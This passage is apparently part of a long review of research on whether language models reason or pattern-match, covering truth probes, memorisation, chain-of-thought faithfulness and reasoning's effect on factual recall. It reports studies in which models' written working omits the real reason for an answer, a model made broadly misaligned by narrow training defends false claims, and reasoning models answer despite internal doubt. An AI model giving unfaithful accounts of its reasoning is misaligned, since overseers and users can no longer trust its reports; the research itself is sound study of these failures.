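The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct answer to almost all the sums in that 5%, though it had seen only wrong answers to them. It then memorised the wrong answers and produced those instead, while still adding new numbers correctly. It also continued to compute the correct answers to the memorised sums. When Du and colleagues read layer 2 as if it were the output, it gave the correct first digit for about 50% of these sums and the memorised one for about 10%. At layer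 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

Du and colleagues found the same with two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When they removed the mentor's identity from the hidden states of a model that had memorised a wrong answer, that answer became much less likely. The model had partly used the mentor's identity to produce the answer, even though memorising the answer made this step unnecessary.

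This weakens a common argument for pattern matching, that a model which gives a memorised answer did no reasoning. But these models computed correct results and then overrode them with false ones, so computing the right result doesn't guarantee truthfulness. The experiment used tiny models and tasks in which a single rule was correct 95% of the time. Memorised facts about the real world rarely follow a rule as dependable as addition.

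Researchers also dispute what "adding" means here. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a large set of rules of thumb that together single out an answer, instead of the column-by-column method taught at school. For example, one rule might favour answers between 5,000 and 6,000, and another answers that end in 7. This description fits Du and colleagues' finding that their model memorised wrong sums by slightly shifting the patterns that neurons in its higher layers responded to.

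The rules in this model gave nearly perfect answers to sums that weren't in the training data, and a rule's partial result is an intermediate result in the sense that matters here. Some critics still consider a bag of heuristics pattern matching by definition. A stronger criticism is that such rules may not extend far enough. Rules fitted to four-digit numbers may fail on five-digit ones, while someone who knows the school method can add numbers of any length.

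### Looking for separate parts

If recall and reasoning are different processes, they might depend on different parts of a model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such parts. When they disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had linked to recall, accuracy fell by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. When they disabled the parts linked to reasoning, accuracy fell by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions.

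The evidence is thin. The paper used only 30 questions of each kind, so a fall of 15% amounts to four or five questions. It also says that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning, but it lists layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning and layers as late as 19 and 25 as specialised for recall. One of the reasoning questions is what continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. Most models could answer that from memory.

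Other researchers have looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates the two. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 maths problems with 200 trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. However, a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 0.99, so the direction may reflect little more than whether the prompt is a maths problem. The direction also changed in a version of the model trained further on maths with reinforcement learning. The groups were just as easy to separate, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was only about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

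*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* reports systematic differences in model internals between benchmarks that rely mostly on knowledge and those that rely mostly on reasoning. For 24 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured how widely a model's attention spread over the prompt at each layer and how many of its hidden-state values were close to zero. They treat knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum and make no causal claims. That caution seems right, because maths problems and trivia questions differ in many ways besides the reasoning they require. The Dallas experiment avoids this problem by changing an intermediate result within a single question.

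### Whether the written working produces the answer

Reading a model's chain of thought may not be enough to learn how it reached its answer. The model writes down intermediate results, but it could have settled on the answer first and then written a plausible justification. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that think at length before answering on 158 Chinese puzzles with small changes to their wording. One asks whether a square that loses a side still has the same number of corners. Models may reply that it now has five, probably because of the better-known puzzle in which someone cuts off a corner. Without help, the models solved only 28% of the puzzles on average. This supports the pattern-matching view, at least for models from early 2025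 such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, average accuracy rose to 85%. The supplied answer must therefore have caused most of the correct responses. Yet the models mentioned it in their working only 20% of the time on average, from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for one version of Grok 3 Mini, so the working often left out the main reason for the answer.

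Wu and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like reasoning is justification after the fact. They gave five of the models a full chain of thought for each puzzle but masked the answer wherever it appeared. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 77% when the answer was left visible. They conclude that models depend on answers more than on reasoning. But these five models averaged only 29% with no help, so the masked chain of thought doubled their accuracy. Accuracy was still 46% when every sentence that gave the answer away was removed. Models that copy an answer from the prompt may also behave differently when there is no answer to copy.

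The two-step experiments provide evidence that models can use written working to reach an answer. Balesni and colleagues' models were at chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, but were usually right when they could write the spouse's name, "Hay", first. They couldn't have settled on the city in advance, because they couldn't reach it without writing the name. Similarly, Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing how to do a calculation strongly influenced models' written solutions to maths problems. Working is therefore more likely to be faithful when a model can't reach the answer without it. When the question is easy or the answer is already in the prompt, the working may play no part in producing the answer.

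Researchers can test this as they did with the Dallas prompt, by altering an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match. When the working is written out, they only have to edit the text, as Nadgir and colleagues did when they inserted wrong steps into the working for their equations. For the question about statehood, a researcher could change "Obama was born in Hawaii" to "Obama was born in Illinois" and let the model continue. If it answers 1818, it has used the written step. If it still answers 1959, it either got the year from somewhere else or corrected the error, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

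## The objection that detecting truth is not understanding it

If a probe correctly classifies "Obama was born in Honolulu" as true from a model's hidden states, a sceptic can still deny that the model understands the sentence. There are three possible objections, and each needs a different kind of experiment to test it. The probe may have worked out the answer itself, using other information in the hidden states. The model may hold the answer but never use it, as a tree's rings record its age without affecting how it grows. Or the model may use a signal that tracks something other than truth, such as what most people say.

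### Whether the probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its probes tested for grammar rather than truth. They read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

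A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes seem equally good at grammar, but the network could have learned almost any labelling. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

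The warning applies directly to Azaria and Mitchell's early truth detector, which was a network with three hidden layers, and less to the linear probes in later work. A linear probe also has no store of facts, so if it correctly classifies a statement about Obama's birthplace after training only on other topics, the knowledge must have come from the language model, unless the statement's wording reveals the answer.

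Control tasks have problems too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test had shown the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

The objection has more force when a probe could learn a rule, such as how to keep track of a moving object. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studied such a case, using a model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot around an 8 by 8 grid. Each training text contained five pairs of starting and finished grids, followed by a program that turned each start into its finish, but none of the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples,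 and probes could often read the robot's position and direction partway through a program.

However, the hidden states might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands. Random labels wouldn't have worked, because they destroy the rule that the probe would be learning. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new positions from the old hidden states. If those states contained only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones.

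These are the probes' average scores for the robot's current position, its direction and whether an obstacle is in front of it:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did worse with the new meanings, so the hidden states must contain more than the commands. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* overstates this result when it reports that the probe didn't change its behaviour to match the altered meanings. The new probes did fairly well, and the most powerful one did almost as well as it had with the original meanings. Some of that success is expected, because a probe can turn the original position into the swapped one by mirroring the robot's path.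 The experiment shows that part of the signal comes from the model, but not how much.

### Information that the model does not use

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give an example of accurate information that isn't a belief. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe may likewise extract accurate probabilities that aren't the model's beliefs, because training optimizes the probe for accuracy and doesn't change the model.

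They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. To test whether the model uses a pattern, researchers have to alter it, as Marks and Tegmark did with their truth direction.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth directions play a part in drawing conclusions. One of their texts starts with the question of whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. It then gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, followed by a statement that one of the answers is correct.

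A belief should respond to evidence, and the probes' outputs did. In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on texts without premises gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premises preceded them, 0.78 when the premises supported them, and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them.

Schouten and colleagues then shifted the hidden states of the premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B. The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of answers the premises contradicted rose. The model therefore uses the premises' position along the direction when it processes the conclusion. But the researchers measured the effect with the same direction rather than with the model's answers, so we can't tell how much the direction affects the model's output.

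Irrelevant premises also changed the probe's probabilities. For the probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise changed the probability 0.90 times as much as the relevant premises did, and a string of random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. Training the probe on texts with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52. The ratios measure only the size of the change, so irrelevant premises may raise the probability as often as they lower it, while relevant ones moved it in the right direction on average. Still, a person whose confidence changed this much after reading random characters would not be weighing evidence very well.

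### Signals that only coincide with truth

The best-known evidence that probes find something other than truth comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's tests with negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's detector for LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics, such as animals and cities, classified scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing.

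Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by adding the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the probes' training data. The probes' accuracy on the negated scientific statements still rose only to 53–60%.

Burns and colleagues' method, designed to work without labels, did no better, scoring 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had met the requirement that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to one simply by detecting "not". Subtracting each group's average hidden state should have prevented this, but did not for these sentences.

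Later work on negation by Bürger and colleagues and by Bao and colleagues has made some of this out of date. But Levinstein and Herrmann also make a conceptual argument that doesn't depend on negation. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, so they can't use "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among settled statements, "true" applies to the same statements as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still pass the test.

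Testing models on common misconceptions partly addresses the objection, because popular opinion is wrong in those cases. Researchers still rely on experts for the labels, so these tests can't separate truth from expert opinion.

Logical consistency doesn't solve the problem either. Let x be a statement and P(x) the claim that most people believe it. Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

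If the probability that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.8, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.2. A probe could give the first number to a statement and the second to its negation, and it would satisfy Burns and colleagues' condition perfectly. It would have to treat the negated sentence oddly, as "false or unpopular", so it is a weaker alternative than a probe that treats both sentences alike. Schouten and colleagues cite a stronger result by Farquhar and others, who proved that for any probe found by this method, some arbitrary probe fits the training condition equally well.

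Another possibility is that the detected signal tracks what is "true according to the text so far". Schouten and colleagues found some sign of this in OLMo 7B, whose chat version seemed more inclined to treat a stated premise as true even when it conflicted with the model's own assessment. Role-playing is a stronger test, because a model playing Charles Darwin should make claims that it would otherwise treat as false.

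In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled a truth probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

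Training on 300 questions answered in character made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. When a challenger asked "Are you sure?" and added that many experts disagree, the model maintained these falsehoods only 14% of the time.

Training a model on bad medical advice had a deeper effect. Narrow training on harmful material like this can make a model malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. The misaligned model defended 56% of the false statements it was tested on and reasoned from 82% of them.

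The probe therefore tracks more than what the model is currently saying, and its scores are loosely related to how firmly the model defends a claim. A more thorough method of character training made the model defend 62% of its character's false beliefs, more than the misaligned model did, but raised the probe scores by only about 0.12. For individual statements, the correlation between probe score and defence was 0.21.

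The scores for the characters' false beliefs fit the sceptics' objection better. These beliefs scored 0.43 after the first kind of training, which implies about 0.38 before it. If the probe measured only truth, statements about the aether should have scored close to 0. The high starting score may reflect how plausible these statements sound or how often old books assert them. It may also come partly from the chat format, which shifts the probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe could be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

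### Four standards for belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers propose four standards for counting a model's internal signal as a belief (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). A signal can meet these standards to varying degrees. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may not want them, so Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead.

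**Accuracy** means the signal is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. Truth probes largely meet this standard for simple, settled statements, but that is little evidence of how they perform on disputed ones.

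**Coherence** means that the signal doesn't change when a claim is reworded and is logically consistent, including for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The evidence is mixed. Newer models do better on negation, and Bao and colleagues' probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or". But Haller and colleagues found that rewording and translation can weaken the signal, and Schouten and colleagues found that it was affected by irrelevant premises, which should have had almost no effect.

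**Uniformity** means one way of reading the signal works for every subject. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from numbers to Spanish vocabulary in the larger models, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that standard probes transferred poorly between cities, medicines and word meanings. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity. They treat this standard as partly practical, because if a model tracked truth differently for each subject, nobody could read its beliefs about a new one. A more complicated method could still count as uniform if researchers learned where to look for each kind of statement.

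**Use** means that the model relies on the signal as a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start to recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's experiment is less demanding because they asked the model only for a verdict of true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues came closer because shifting Llama 3 8B towards "true" affected its answers to factual prompts. Use is hard to test in general because its effects depend on what the model is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but produce quite different outputs.

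On this evidence, large models have something that partly meets all four standards, at least for simple facts. The evidence is strongest for accuracy and weakest for use.

### The case that models cannot understand

Some sceptics think no probe result could settle the matter. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it can't give useful advice.

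Bender and Koller made a partial exception for computer code. According to Jin and Rinard, they conceded that a system could learn what programs mean from programs paired with tests, provided its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model wasn't equipped to do this, but it still learned something about the robot's movements. However, every training text included the complete grids from before and after the program ran, and ordinary writing rarely comes with such an exact record of the world it describes. The result undermines the claim that next-token prediction can never lead to meaning, but it doesn't show how much meaning a model can learn from ordinary text.

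Murray Shanahan made a related point about knowledge in 2022, arguing that a basic language model only models which words tend to follow others, so it "knows" things in the way an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, for example, developed a truth direction even though it was trained only for prediction.

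The reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some environments don't reward true beliefs, so they regard the question of whether language models have beliefs as largely empirical. They also say they haven't fully answered the complaint that language models lack a model of the world.

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They consider "hallucination" a misleading word for a chatbot's errors, because the same process produces its true and false statements and is directed at neither truth nor falsehood. A model could have a truth direction and still fit this description, just as a salesman may know which of his claims are true and not care. If models track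 truth as a means to prediction, that fits the accusation. It would be more relevant to know what a model was rewarded for in training, which differs between a base model and one trained to decline when it lacks an answer.

In 1981, Ned Block argued against judging understanding by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and replies by looking up the next line. It could pass as a person, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who wrote the conversations.

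No real language model is such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, no computer could store all those that did. A model could still combine a smaller table with rules for filling the gaps, so researchers need to test cases that a table wouldn't contain. Jin and Rinard included such a test. Their training programs all had at least six commands, so the model couldn't recall the robot's positions for shorter programs. Block's argument is a reason to look inside a system with probes and interventions, and it counts less against a model whose internal steps researchers can trace.

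### What the word "understanding" adds

Functionalists in philosophy hold that a state is a belief if it responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs and guides action as a belief does, whatever the system is made of. If they are right, a signal that fully met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards would be a belief, or close to one. Sceptics who think belief also requires contact with the world would not accept that meeting those standards is enough.

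Herrmann and Levinstein cite two opposite answers to that demand. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things for reasons outside the model, much as a person can refer to Aristotle through a long chain of earlier speakers. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning can come from how concepts relate to one another inside the model.

Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several levels of understanding instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that links the different ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a mechanism that produces them.

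By this account, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku indicate conceptual understanding, and their connection to Dallas and Austin indicates some understanding of the world. Du and colleagues' small model, which learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, came closer to principled understanding. Grading understanding this way describes the evidence better than a single verdict, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding requires senses or intentions.

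A model described in Communications of the ACM illustrates which of these disputes are empirical. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained it on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave usable routes. But the street map they reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that don't exist, and the model proposed impossible routes when they added closures and diversions. Experiments can establish how accurate such a map is, whether the model relies on it and when it fails. They can also establish whether the model or the probe computes a truth signal, whether altering the signal changes the model's answers, and whether the signal follows truth or popular opinion when the two differ.

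Two people could agree on all those results and still disagree about whether the taxi model understood Manhattan. One might say that a mostly accurate map that guides the model's routes is enough, while the other might say that nothing can understand a street without having been in one. Better probes won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what "understanding" means.

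## Whether reasoning before answering makes factual answers truer

Models answer simple factual questions more accurately when they write a chain of thought first, even though a question like "In which city was Barack Obama born?" has no steps to work through. If models answer these questions by looking up stored facts, reasoning first should make no difference. Even so, both sides of the debate can use this result as evidence.

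### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can run with reasoning switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference must come from how the model uses what it has stored. The researchers asked 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA-Verified dataset and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates. The models had no access to search.

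For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with 2 correct answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 0.02, a pass@10 of about 0.19 and a pass@100 of 1. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while large values of k show which answers the model can reach at all.

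Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models reach correct answers they could hardly ever produce without it. At high values of k, though, reasoning could raise pass@k just by making the guesses more varied, since even a program that guessed a stranger's birthday at random 100 times would hit the right date in about 24% of cases. But reasoning also raised pass@1, which more varied guessing wouldn't do.

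If reasoning helped by breaking questions into parts, it should help most with questions that have several parts, such as the one about Hawaii. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence of a larger gain on the questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as needing reasoning or several steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data were compatible with no gain on those questions. This is a weak test because about 90% of the questions need only a single fact, which leaves few complex ones to compare. Still, breaking questions into parts can't explain the gain on single-fact questions.

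### Filler words and related facts

The extra text may help whatever its content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, then results got worse.

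In one example, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. In its chain of thought, the model had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when the reasoning was replaced with filler of the same length.

Filler only gives the model more hidden states in which to work in parallel. It can't give the model a longer sequence of steps, because its words are fixed in advance and can't carry an intermediate result forward the way a written "Hawaii" can. The parallel work looks more like a wider search of memory than a derivation.

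But filler never matched full reasoning, so Gekhman and colleagues also examined what the chains of thought contained. They found few derivations but many facts related to the question. They had a language model list these facts, leaving out any that repeated the question or stated its answer. When they switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt, the tested model recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. The lists also worked clearly better than filler of similar length.

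These are the accuracies for a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What precedes the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler as long as the reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that recalls facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning that recalls facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last three rows come from a simulation of choosing among sampled chains of thought, so they are only roughly comparable with the first two. Still, the comparison suggests that filler alone provides at least three-quarters of the gain in ordinary accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to related facts, which seems to describe results over many attempts better than results on the first.

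### False facts along the way

A model that recalls facts while reasoning may recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each recalled fact with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains of thought in which every recalled fact was correct ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

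Hard questions could explain this gap, since they should produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains within each question. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers from flawed chains against the share from clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

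The slope of 0.86 suggests a much smaller effect than the raw gap on EntityQuestions. If the fitted line runs close to the origin, false facts cut the share of correct answers by about 14%, compared with 55% in the raw figures. Sampling error may account for some of that 14%, because some questions had as few as ten chains of one kind, and this sort of noise tends to flatten a fitted line. It is plausible that false facts make correct answers less likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

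### What each side can claim

Defenders of the retrieval view can explain this as recall. They would say the related facts strengthen an association that was too weak to produce the answer by itself, much as someone might remember a singer's name after humming the song, without inferring it. Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of related facts "factual priming", after the finding in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

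Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to a question about the tenth king of Nepal offer some evidence of reasoning. The model answered incorrectly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when the prompt included the facts it had recalled, except the one that gave the answer. When the prompt contained filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Counting along a list uses intermediate results to reach an answer, and the same procedure would find the sixth king. A sceptic could reply that the model was reciting a memorised list, as people recite the alphabet to find the letter after Q.

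The experiments don't distinguish between these readings. The researchers compared the lists of facts with meaningless filler, not with facts on the same topic that were useless for deriving the answer. They also removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, in which case the model only had to pick it out.

The results do rule out the simplest form of retrieval, in which each question either matches a stored entry or doesn't. Whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on the text before the answer, and the model can write some of that text itself.

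### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the models the passage leading up to each one. If a model could then supply the fact without reasoning, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. To pass any of these tests, a model had to give more correct than incorrect responses over eight attempts.

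The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. Reasoning reduced this share to 11–12%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it hadn't stored. This fits the idea that reasoning helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inferring answers from other facts would produce some of the same pattern, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it.

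Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with facts from rarely viewed pages than with facts from popular ones. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

Reasoning before answering also nearly removed the reversal curse in GPT-5, cutting the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Reasoning may help because the model writes down candidate answers and checks each in the direction it learned the fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that chains of thought often list candidate answers. Proposing and checking candidates would be a form of reasoning built out of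 look-ups, but neither group tested whether this produces the gain.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it might otherwise. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. The leading passage may also help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

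### Reasoning and declining to answer

Training models to reason has sometimes made them worse at declining to answer when they lack the information. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one, the model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but isn't told the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting necessary information from maths and science problems.

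One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often when they should have, and the decline was present even in maths and science, where their training had focused. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it became no better, and sometimes worse, at declining.

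The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but still don't decline to answer. So models may have the information they need to decline without it determining their answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models abstain less because their training rewards correct final answers. In another series of models, Tülu 3, the training stage that used such rewards reduced abstention. A prompt describing when to decline helped both reasoning and ordinary models, which suggests that the problem is partly a habit of answering. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, both old by 2026. Most of the questions lack a necessary detail or rest on a false premise, so the results offer less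 evidence about what happens when a model hasn't stored a fact.

### Errors that reasoning introduces

Reasoning can also lead a model to misstate a fact it would otherwise get right. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights. For each wrong solution, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the fault was a false fact, turned that fact into a separate question. The small model then answered the question without the surrounding text, and it was correct in nearly 70% of these cases.

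Hu and colleagues conclude that the small models had the knowledge but were misled by their earlier reasoning. Simhi and colleagues used misleading prompts to cause similar errors in models that knew the answer, whereas here the model wrote the misleading text itself. But a model that makes an error only occasionally will usually avoid it on a second attempt, with or without the context. Rerunning the faulty step in its original context would show how many of the mistakes were such occasional errors.

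False facts in a chain of thought can also enter the model's weights during training. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole chain of thought more likely, including any false statements in it. For example, if a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then gives the right answer, training also reinforces the false statement.

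In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether six open models learn false statements from their own reasoning. They extracted false statements from chains of thought that had earned a reward, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tracked how often later versions of the model chose the false statement. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

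The rise was almost as large for statements that the models had immediately retracted. The models also became less likely to decline questions about the rewarded falsehoods, by 7.23% on average. A chain of thought can therefore correct an error within one answer and still make the model more likely to repeat it later.

The effect on any one falsehood is small, and choosing an option in a test doesn't mean the model would produce the same falsehood unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, but they also found that the probability of generating the rewarded statements rose sharply after the training step that rewarded them. The number of false statements may matter more than the size of the effect on each, since 25–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact.

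### Whether reasoning hides fabrications or exposes them

A wrong answer can be harder to catch when it follows a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and wrongly answered "during the summer", both with and without reasoning. A detector gave the answer a high fabrication score without reasoning, but only an average score when it followed several plausible reasoning steps.

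On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the model's confidence became a worse detector of wrong answers, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.77. The same happened with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy rose from 67.4% to 87.9% while its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. After reasoning, this model gave high probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

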